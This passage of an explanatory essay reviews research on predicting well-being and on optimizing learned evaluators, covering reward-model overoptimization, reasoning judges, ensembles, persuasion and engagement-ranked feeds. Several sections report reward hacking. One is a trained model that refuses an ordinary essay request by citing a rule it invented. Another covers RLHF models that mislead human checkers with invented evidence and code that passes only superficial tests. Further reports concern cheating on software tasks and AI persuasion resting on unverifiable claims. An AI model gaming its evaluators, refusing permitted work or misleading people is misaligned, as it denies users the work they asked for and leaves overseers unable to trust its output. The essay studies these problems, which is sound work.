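| Choice between two lives | The majority's preference | 66–68% | 71% | Machine loses narrowly |
| Choice between two lives | The same person, four weeks earlier | 66–68% | 74% | Machine loses |
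| Funnier joke | Companions, including close friends and spouses | 61% | 57% | Machine leads |
| Self-rated personality | Facebook friends | r = 0.56 | r = 0.49 | Machine leads |
| Self-rated personality | Spouse | Ahead only with 300 or more Likes | | Near tie |
| Treatment wishes (majority rule) | Surrogate the patient chose | | | Tie |
| Survey answers | The same person, two weeks earlier | About 68% | 79.5% | Machine loses |
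| Desire for a particular partner | None | Nothing predicted | | Failure |

In these studies, machines predicted more accurately than strangers and friends did. Results were mixed when machines were compared with the people closest to someone. The joke recommender was more accurate than spouses, the Facebook model was roughly as accurate as they were, and the majority rule tied with the people patients had chosen to speak for them. Where researchers compared a machine with the person's own earlier answer, the earlier answer was more accurate.

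That last predictor is also easy to improve by asking the person the same question more than once. In the life-story survey, each answer matches the person's settled preference about 85% of the time. If Marta answered a question three times and her errors were independent, her most frequent answer would match her settled preference 94% of the time and predict her next answer 81% of the time. When the target is her own choices, asking her three times would be 13 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5.4.

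## Prediction studies: well-being and the course of a life

Asking Marta three times shows what she would choose, but the choice may still be bad for her. An evaluator meant to improve on her choices has to learn from records of how people fare. Those records are harder to collect than choices, so some researchers started with people's judgements of how pleasant a short scene is.

### Ranking short scenes

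*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset for testing whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgements. One task is named after utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about as much well-being as possible. Online workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, from the viewpoint of a typical American. In one pair, someone eats something that looked sweet but tastes sour, which is an apple in one scenario and a capsule of laundry detergent in the other. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers removed those that caused substantial disagreement. The task has about 23,000 pairs.

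The model scores each scenario separately. Training uses the same Bradley-Terry penalty as in Marta's toy case and produces a utility evaluator whose target is pleasantness. The best model of 2020 ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly, and 67% on a harder set that the researchers had filtered to remove superficial cues. A crude model that ignores word order scored 68% on the ordinary pairs and 43% on the hard ones, so a good part of the 82% may require only associating words such as "cancer" with unpleasantness.

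Another of the models ranked 80% of ordinary pairs correctly but assigned some absurd utilities. It gave winning $100,000 a score of 15.2, winning $101,000 a score of 14.9, and winning $101,101 only 11.5. It also scored the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident, so a planner using it would have chosen extinction over the accident. A current language model would probably not make these particular mistakes, but a test on ordinary pairs would not have revealed them in the 2020 model.

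Mazeika and colleagues used the same training method for their video evaluator. The clips were silent and lasted 14 seconds on average. The researchers kept only pairs that nine people had compared and at least eight had agreed on. The best model got 86.7% of pairs right. It put sets of three or four clips in exactly the right order 44.6% of the time, against 17% for guessing. Most of its ability came from earlier training on recognising human actions, without which it scored only 63% on pairs.

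The model's 86.7% is slightly below what the average rater would score on the same pairs. If at least eight of nine raters agree on every pair, the average rater matches the panel's verdict at least 89% of the time. That figure overstates the raters' accuracy a little, because the researchers selected the pairs for agreement, but the comparison gives no evidence that the model judged better than the raters. The selection also removed the close pairs, where people would most want help.

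Both datasets contain judgements of short scenes, not whole lives. The workers who ranked learning of a cancer on one's birthday as less bad than learning of it on one's wedding day were imagining both events, so their answers include any errors they made in affective forecasting. The video raters watched the clips, but their feelings while watching a 14-second clip are weak evidence of how it feels to live through the event, and even weaker evidence of whether it was worth living through. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman in labour, who may be in severe pain and extremely happy at the same time.

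### Life satisfaction in surveys

Large surveys ask people about their own lives, which is closer to what an evaluator needs. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) used answers from more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the US to predict how satisfied each person was with life. It compared ordinary linear regression, which adds up a fixed contribution from each fact, with more flexible methods. The best of the flexible methods was gradient boosting, which fits a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

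They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. Guessing the average for everyone scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The standard facts in the table include age, health, income and marital status. The full set has 67 questions in the American survey and about 450 in each of the others, excluding questions about mental health and other direct measures of well-being.

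| Survey | Regression, standard facts | Boosting, standard facts | Regression, all facts | Boosting, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| UK | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| US | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The better algorithm adds at most 0.03, while the extra facts add between 0.09 and 0.19. Other studies report results in a similar range. In *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures*, 37 facts explained 34% of the variation in students' life satisfaction, and the best five alone explained 31%. In *Predicting wellbeing in empty-nesters*, the models explained slightly more than a third of the variation in life satisfaction and about a quarter of the variation in happiness. In *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity*, plain regression predicted life satisfaction better than every more flexible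 method tested, but the test set had only about 296 people, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

Oparina and colleagues take the repeatability of the ratings, 0.59, as the highest R² anyone could reach. By that measure, the best models explain about half of the explainable variance. If satisfaction is roughly normally distributed, the German model with all the facts could identify the more satisfied of two people about 69% of the time, against a ceiling of about 78%.

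The German model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with people's answers, and people's forecasts of their own feelings averaged 0.28, but the two numbers come from different tasks. The model estimated how satisfied people already were from 450 answers about their present lives, whereas people forecasting their feelings had to predict their reactions to events that hadn't happened. Nobody asked a friend, or a stranger with the same 450 answers, to make the model's predictions. A person's own rating from two weeks earlier would predict slightly better than the model, with a correlation of 0.59.

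Some published figures look much higher because they measure something easier. Momen (2025), in *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI*, reports 93.8% accuracy on a Danish survey of 19,000 people. The same model had a macro F1 score of 73%, which weights every category equally, however few people are in it. This gap suggests that one category was much bigger than the rest. If 92% of people are satisfied, predicting "satisfied" for everyone is right 92% of the time but has a macro F1 of only 48%.

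### Asking a language model how satisfied someone is

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four language models could predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from short profiles. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for linear regression. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the same survey, while the language models got no examples. The prompts also asked for an answer from 0 to 10, although the survey's scale starts at 1, which may have slightly increased the language models' error.

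The errors followed a pattern, though. With personal circumstances held equal, life satisfaction in the surveyed countries ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it, but the language models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level. The models underestimated satisfaction in Latin American countries such as Mexico and Colombia, and overestimated it in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. All four gave too little weight to how free people felt, and three gave too much to education. Errors were generally larger in poorer countries with less internet access, and largest for people who were dissatisfied with their lives, so an evaluator with these errors would be least reliable for the people who most need their lives to improve.

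The researchers think the models learned from what people in rich countries write about, which is plausible. Telling one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that satisfaction tends to be lower in sub-Saharan Africa brought its predictions there closer to the survey results, but also changed its predictions for countries not mentioned in the message.

In another experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed the models fabricated research papers claiming, for instance, that using origami birds as messengers makes people more satisfied and that talking to household objects makes them less satisfied. Three of the models then gave intermediate scores to activities that fell between the two, such as sending paper animals as living mail. The researchers see this as evidence that the models rely on similar wording rather than understanding. The evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because a careful person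 who believed both papers might well make the same guesses.

These models were small even by 2025 standards. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) tested six newer models in September 2026 on 93,901 people from 66 countries to study how widely the predictions varied. Among people at the same income level, the predictions of five models varied 53–60% less than the real answers, and those of the sixth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, varied 24% less.

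As with predicted choices, good predictions should have less than the full spread. If a predictor explains 30% of the variation and gives each person the average for people like them, its predictions will have √0.3, or 55%, of the real spread. Gemini's 24% narrower spread would be right only if it explained about 57% of the variation, which is almost the noise ceiling. More likely, Gemini spreads its guesses too widely. Powdthavee found that ordinary regression narrowed the spread too.

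### The Fragile Families Challenge

All of these models estimate how satisfied people are at the time of the survey. Predicting how a life will go is harder. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers tried it on the same data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, describes the results. The data came from a study that has followed thousands of American families since their children's births around 2000. Teams received the data recorded up to age nine and predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

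To predict grades, the teams had 12,942 variables and the results of 2,121 children to learn from. The researchers tested the predictions on children whose grades the teams hadn't seen. The best entry had an R² of 0.19, enough to tell which of two children would get better grades about 64% of the time if the grades were normally distributed. For all six outcomes, the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

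The R² values for different outcomes aren't easy to compare because some outcomes are more common than others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that 21% of the training cases involved a layoff and only 6% an eviction.

### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They divide the error into two parts:

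expected squared error = variation among people with identical records + squared error in estimating those people's average

Prediction error has two parts. Irreducible error remains because no algorithm can tell apart two people with identical records. Learning error arises because the algorithm has too few examples to learn from. If all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, so data on 2,121 children can't show what happens to children with each one.

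The interviews suggest three reasons why children with the same record get different grades. One is missing data. Lola's grade average was 3.75 out of 4, much higher than the 3.04 the best algorithm predicted. While her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour had got Lola ready for school every morning, and no survey question covered that.

Noisy measurement is another source of error. The survey asked children how close they felt to their mothers, and the lowest of the four answers was "not very close". Hennessey chose it, although she and her mother physically fought and her mother sometimes threw her out. The outcome can also be a bad measure. Charles usually got good grades at his online school, but during the term that counted he was working in the basement, where he played video games. He reported a GPA of 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15.

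The third reason is that some outcomes can't be predicted from the records. Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed, and she later dropped out of school. These events all happened after the last data the teams received.

A better model given the same records can reduce only the learning error. A language model might do this because it was trained on a great deal of text about families and doesn't have to learn everything from 2,121 children. National registers that cover whole populations would also help by supplying many more cases, though they probably wouldn't include details like Lola's neighbour. Reducing the errors from missing data and bad measurement would take better questions, or a model that can use an interview instead of boxes on a form. Averaging Charles's grades over several terms would remove most of the effect of the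 basement. Nothing available when Bella was nine would have revealed her father's death.

The interviews can't show how much each cause contributes. The researchers deliberately chose many children whose grades the algorithm had predicted badly. Families explaining a bad year in hindsight will also usually find a reason for it, such as the loss of a father, even though other children keep their grades up after the same loss.

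This failure is less discouraging for an evaluator of simulated futures than it first appears. Whoever predicted Bella's grades had to foresee her father's death. For a simulated future, the world model would have to predict the death, and the evaluator would only have to judge what her life would be like afterwards. Predicting life satisfaction from surveys is closer to the evaluator's task, because the surveys describe people's circumstances at the time they answer. Even there, the best models fail to predict about half of the explainable variation.

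### Who is happy and what would make someone happier

An evaluator has to compare different futures for the same person. These studies compare different people, so even high accuracy in them would not show that a model can do this.

Suppose half of the people at Marta's firm are sociable and half are reserved, and the firm offers all of them a transfer. Moving lowers everyone's rating of their life by one point, from 8 to 7 for sociable people and from 5 to 4 for reserved people. But 80% of the sociable people accept, because they expect to make friends easily, and only 20% of the reserved people do.

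A survey of the firm would find that movers average

0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4

and that those who stayed average

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6

A model given only who moved would correctly predict that movers are 0.8 points more satisfied on average. A planner who relied on this model would advise everybody to move, and everybody who moved because of the advice would lose a point of satisfaction. Sociability is a *confounder* here, meaning that it affects both whether people move and how satisfied they are.

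A second model's only input is whether a person is sociable. It explains 90% of the variation in satisfaction, far more than any of the real studies, but gives Marta the same score whether she moves or stays. The first model explains only 10%. Neither model helps her decide, and this can't be inferred from their R² values.

Including sociability alongside the move solves the problem in this example, because movers are one point worse off within each group. In real data, nobody can be sure that the list of confounders is complete. Satisfaction can also affect the predictors. Good relationships were among the strongest predictors that Oparina and colleagues found, and they probably do make people more satisfied, but satisfied people may also be easier to live with. In the British data, one of the top three predictors was feeling very relaxed, which may be more a sign of a good life than a cause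 of one. Oparina and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and call studying causes the natural next step.

Changing one fact in a language model's input doesn't solve this problem. Powdthavee gave 2,000 of his profiles each of the ten possible income levels in turn, leaving everything else the same. Claude Sonnet 5's predictions rose by 0.15 points per level. This figure measures how much the model's guess depends on the stated income. It would equal the effect of a pay rise only if the model had learned what pay rises do, but the model was only asked to guess how a person with that profile would answer.

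Simulated futures help with part of the problem. If moving makes people less satisfied because they see less of their friends, a good world model will include the lonely evenings, and the evaluator can score those directly. But scoring them correctly still requires knowing whether lonely evenings make people unhappy or mostly happen to people who were already unhappy. The firm could test this most directly by choosing at random which willing employees to transfer, then asking all the willing employees, including those who stayed, how their lives are going a year later. Even then, it would learn only the average effect on people who were willing to go, and Marta might not be one of them.

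## Experiments: searching hard for what a learned evaluator scores highly

Surveys cover lives that people happened to lead, but a planner would pick the futures its evaluator scores highest. Nobody has tested this kind of selection on human lives. Researchers have tested it many times on chatbot answers, because a language model can write thousands of answers to one question and a judge can score them all.

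### A model in place of people

The founding experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to measure how the true quality of answers changes as a search pushes up a reward model's score. That takes a huge number of judgements, and paying people for them would have cost too much. They therefore let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people, and counted whatever this *gold* model preferred as better. The experiment ran like this:

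1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the *proxies*, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They searched for answers that a proxy scored highly.
4. They scored those answers with the gold model, which the search had never consulted.

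They searched in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, much as a planner picks from n simulated futures. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the language model so that its answers score higher. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first, then fell.

One of the instructions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy with 12 million parameters chose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. When it chose from 100, it picked a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and on this riddle some longer searches did better again. The rise and fall is clear only in the average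 over many questions.

### Where the curve turns down

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of search by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original answers and those the search selects. For best-of-n sampling the divergence follows directly from n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Two simple formulas fitted the average gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b ln d)

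The original model's average answer scores 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. Roughly, *a* measures how much the search gains at first, and *b* measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy and the search method.

The slope of the first curve is a − 2bd, so it peaks where d = a/2b, at a gold score of a²/4b. At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

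| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the answer the proxy picks from 60,000 is worse than the one it picks from five, which would score 0.70. The curve is fairly flat near its top, so a developer who searches 1,000 answers instead of 147 loses only about 5% of the gain. But she has to know roughly where the top is, and she can't find it from the proxy's score, which keeps rising past that point.

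The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls more gently, with the whole gain lost at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula's slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold for very small amounts of training.

The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the data afterward.

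The two methods can't be compared by distance alone, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain, partly by making changes unrelated to the score. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies withstood more search. As they grew, b shrank smoothly, and the value of a hardly changed in reinforcement learning. The effect on a planner could be very large. Halving b in the invented example doubles the height of the peak and moves it from d = 2 to d = 4. Since the KL divergence is the square of d, the search could then go through about 24 million answers, instead of 147, before the results got worse.

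More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve it.

The researchers compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the stronger one didn't exploit the proxy any more than the weaker one did. The larger model gained less because its answers were better to begin with, but both peaked at nearly the same distance, and the proxy overrated their answers by about the same amount. This would be reassuring if it held generally, but the researchers tested only two sizes of a model that is very weak by current standards.

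A KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to where it started, only had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score that training could reach at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Fresh labels should help more. If developers pause k times at equal distances to collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gold score of b × d × ln k. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same each time, and the researchers didn't test it. Retraining also wouldn't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from random error, known as the optimiser's curse.

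The experiment is limited because the gold model isn't a person. Of 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy scored a description of a pothole highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. The curves measure how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want, which would be a separate source of error in any evaluator that learned from opinions about Marta's futures. The gold model and the proxies also have the same architecture, so they may share mistakes that a person would notice.

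### Judges that reason first

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then used reinforcement learning to train other language models to score highly with those judges.

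The table shows how well four of the small judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. The last column shows how the gold judge rated the language models trained against them.

| Small judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with marking guides from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
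| 4 billion parameters, reasons, trained on verdicts only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4 billion parameters, reasons, trained on the gold judge's reasoning too | 85.9 | High |

Training against the judges that didn't reason repeated the pattern from 2022. The models ended up with nearly perfect scores from the small judge and poor scores from the gold judge. Neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the drop in gold-judge scores, though larger judges delayed it. The one successful judge in the table had slightly lower agreement than two of those that failed.

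When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, a model trained against the successful judge refused, cited a rule it had made up, and added remarks approving of its refusal. The researchers found the same strategy in all 100 answers they inspected. The gold judge still scored such answers highly after they rewrote its instructions to warn against them. The trained model also beat the baseline system about 90% of the time on the creative-writing questions of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model.

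The trained model's outputs weren't essays, but only a person who read them could tell. The gold score never turned down, so the run was a success by the standard of the 2022 experiment. The trained model had 8 billion parameters and the gold judge about 120 billion, so a weak system can find the weaknesses of a much stronger evaluator if it gets enough attempts.

The small judge had probably learned the gold judge's errors along with its reasoning, so both made the same mistakes. Developers might hope to improve a utility evaluator similarly, by training it on people's explanations as well as their choices. It would then probably agree with people more often, including when they wrongly judge a future to be good.

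A scorer who notices an attempt at cheating still has to decide how to count it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle software tasks of about 11 hours if attempts at cheating counted as failures, and of more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

### Whether accuracy predicts behaviour under search

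Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers that people or programs have already sorted into better and worse. The 2022 experiment weakly supports this practice. Proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons seemed to do about equally well when used to pick the best of 1,000 answers, whatever their size and amount of training data.

The support is now stronger for light search. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 questions on which a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model tested averaged 84%. The researchers then had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests, covering mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their results on these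 tests.

Picking the best of 16 involves very little search, with a KL divergence of about 1.8. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, the benchmark mostly helped to identify the bad ones. Reward models that scored from 50% to 68% produced language models of about the same quality. Some of the top scorers did much worse, because they had been built from a different base model than the language model they were training, or had learned from different kinds of questions. A developer who chose the top-scoring reward model could easily have ended up with one of these.

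*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained against it. Models trained against reward models of similar accuracy differed widely in quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users, reports that its scores track performance in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning much better than those of earlier benchmarks. This suggests that the weak correlation is partly due to the choice of test questions.

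Another part is that accuracy treats all errors alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors slow training down, some hardly matter and some actually help. In the simplest case they analyse, training pushes each possible answer up or down by

P(answer) × (score of the answer − average score)

Suppose a model writes a mediocre answer worth 0.6 half the time, an excellent one worth 1 only 1% of the time, and an answer worth 0 the rest of the time. Its average score is 0.31. Training pushes the model toward an answer by that answer's probability times the amount its score exceeds the average. This is 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007, for the excellent one. Training therefore makes the model give the mediocre answer more consistently, and Shang and colleagues prove that this can last for an arbitrarily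 long time.

If the same model is trained with a less accurate judge, which scores both mediocre and worthless answers at 0, the average score falls to 0.01. Training then makes the mediocre answer slightly less likely and the excellent one more likely, so the model learns better than it did with the more accurate judge.

By the same formula, errors about very rare answers hardly matter, because the push is proportional to how often the model writes them. Rare, wildly overrated futures can still be dangerous, because the proof covers only a fixed length of training, and the errors it tolerates must be exponentially rarer as training gets longer. The proof also doesn't apply to a planner that simply picks the top-scoring future.

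The researchers also designed versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do in training. These usually predicted the results better, but the correlation was still weak in some cases. An evaluator's accuracy alone can't determine how much harm its errors will do, because that also depends on what the system tends to produce and how it searches. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) takes the more direct approach of predicting, before training starts, which known flaws in a particular judge a model will learn to exploit.

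### Asking several evaluators

A common defence is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three evaluators score an ordinary year for Marta at 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2, and a strange one at 6.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The strange year has the higher average, 1.8 against 1.3. A planner that compares each year's lowest score, −1.0 against 1.2, chooses the ordinary year.

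*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in the setting that Gao and colleagues had introduced and found that they helped reduce overoptimization. Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the models in an ensemble often made the same mistakes. *PIRA* (2025), a paper on reward-model training, describes the benefit as "partial robustness".

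This is expected, because disagreement reveals only the errors that the evaluators don't share. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained an apology. If apologies were common among the preferred answers in the training data, every member of an ensemble trained on those data could learn the same thing, and they would all agree.

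### Pictures that a classifier likes best

Critics of Grace's analogy predicted that the image with the highest score for being a face wouldn't look like a face. They were mostly right about ordinary image classifiers. If a program starts from some picture and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the score for "dog", the classifier soon gives "dog" a probability close to 100%, but a person still sees the original picture with a little noise on it.

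In 2019, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues ran the same search on classifiers trained in a different way, and got recognisable animals and objects (*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*). They used *adversarial training*. At each step, the procedure finds the small change to a training image that would most mislead the classifier, and trains the classifier to get the altered image right. In symbols, it minimises the average of

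max over small changes δ of loss(image + δ, correct label)

A classifier trained this way can't rely on faint patterns that people don't see, because the procedure would scramble them. To raise its score for "dog", an image therefore has to include a dog's features.

The result is good evidence against the claim that the highest-scoring image must be meaningless. How the evaluator was trained matters a great deal, and developers can influence that. But the search did not cover all possible images to find the single best one. It began from a blurry image that already had roughly the colours and shapes of the right category, and it could move only a limited distance from there. The pictures it produced also tended to look somewhat surreal.

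Robust classifiers also tend to be less accurate on ordinary photographs, so a developer who compared the two kinds on a standard test would probably choose the ordinary classifier, even though it is a much worse target for search.

Doing the same for futures seems harder. With images, the researchers could define a change that shouldn't matter as one too small for people to notice. For a year of Marta's life, somebody would have to decide which small changes leave its value the same. Moving a meeting by an hour probably does, but leaving out one phone call with her father might not. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of change used in training, as the developers of the Go program KataGo found when new versions of the ring attack still worked.

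### People as the target

None of this shows that people would do better in the evaluator's place. A person who looks through thousands of options can also pick one that merely looks good. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues mention, people judged videos of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and the hand learned only to look as if it was grasping it.

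Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this effect with language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on rewards meant to reflect human approval, then asked people to judge, within a few minutes, whether the models' answers were correct. The tasks were answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs. After training, people approved more answers, but the answers weren't correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the reading questions and 18% for the programs.

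Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but they had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple checks people were likely to run. Judges with more time would presumably have caught more of this. But the life-story survey suggests that people who judge simulated futures may not take more time either.

A system can also change what people think of an option without changing the option. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

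| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| AI | About 14 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had weeks to prepare and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations to Save the Children by an average of 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

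The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had made things up.

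Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade by giving information, and didn't train it on these listeners' reactions. A system trained for a long time on what wins people's approval could well be more persuasive. But some of the people the AI persuaded may have changed their minds for good reasons, rather than because they were misled.

When people collect labels for a utility evaluator, a system that proposes a future shouldn't also be free to argue for it at length. Limiting each description to 50 words would remove much of the AI's advantage, but a judge would also learn less about Marta's year.

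Waiting before asking might help too. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A delayed answer therefore depends much less on the conversation, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because people may have forgotten good arguments as well as bad ones.

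## Deployed systems: feeds and chatbots trained on what people click and approve

Hundreds of millions of people use systems that resemble laboratory searches for high-scoring answers. A social media feed predicts how each user will respond to many posts and shows her the ones that score highest. Developers train chat assistants to give answers that people rate highly. The training data for both mostly record what people clicked or approved at the time, so these systems can show what happens when a planner acts on good predictions of approval.

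### Twitter's two timelines

In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and, for comparison, the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user read these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

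The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
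| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a normal distribution, a user would prefer a random tweet from the algorithm to a random chronological one about 52% of the time, and about 45% of the time if both were political. These estimates are rough because people could only answer yes, no or indifferent. Still, the algorithm matched what users said they wanted only slightly better than showing the latest tweets did, and it did worse for political tweets.

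Its effect on behaviour was much larger. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users, according to a study cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But it was less hostile almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. This analysis was exploratory, and the algorithm had chosen half of the tweets in the pool, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might do better. The result still suggests that asking people what they want replaces the algorithm's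 bias toward angry, partisan tweets with a bias toward the reader's own side.

### One more post

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a gap between what users click on and what they want can arise even if a platform cares only about making its users happy, not about advertising. In the paper's model, a user has two sets of preferences. Her impulsive side reacts to each post immediately and may keep her scrolling to the next one. Her reflective side decides whether to open the feed, and whether to leave when no impulse keeps her scrolling. The model treats her reflective preferences as what she really wants.

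Suppose Marta opens a feed in which each post is worth v = 2 to her while she is still interested. The time it takes is worth W = 1 to her elsewhere, so she gains 1 per post. After each post there is a probability q = 0.8 that she is still interested. Once she has had enough, each post has a probability p of drawing her into another one, which costs her time and gives her nothing. On average,

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

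net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

| p | Posts viewed | Net benefit to Marta |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
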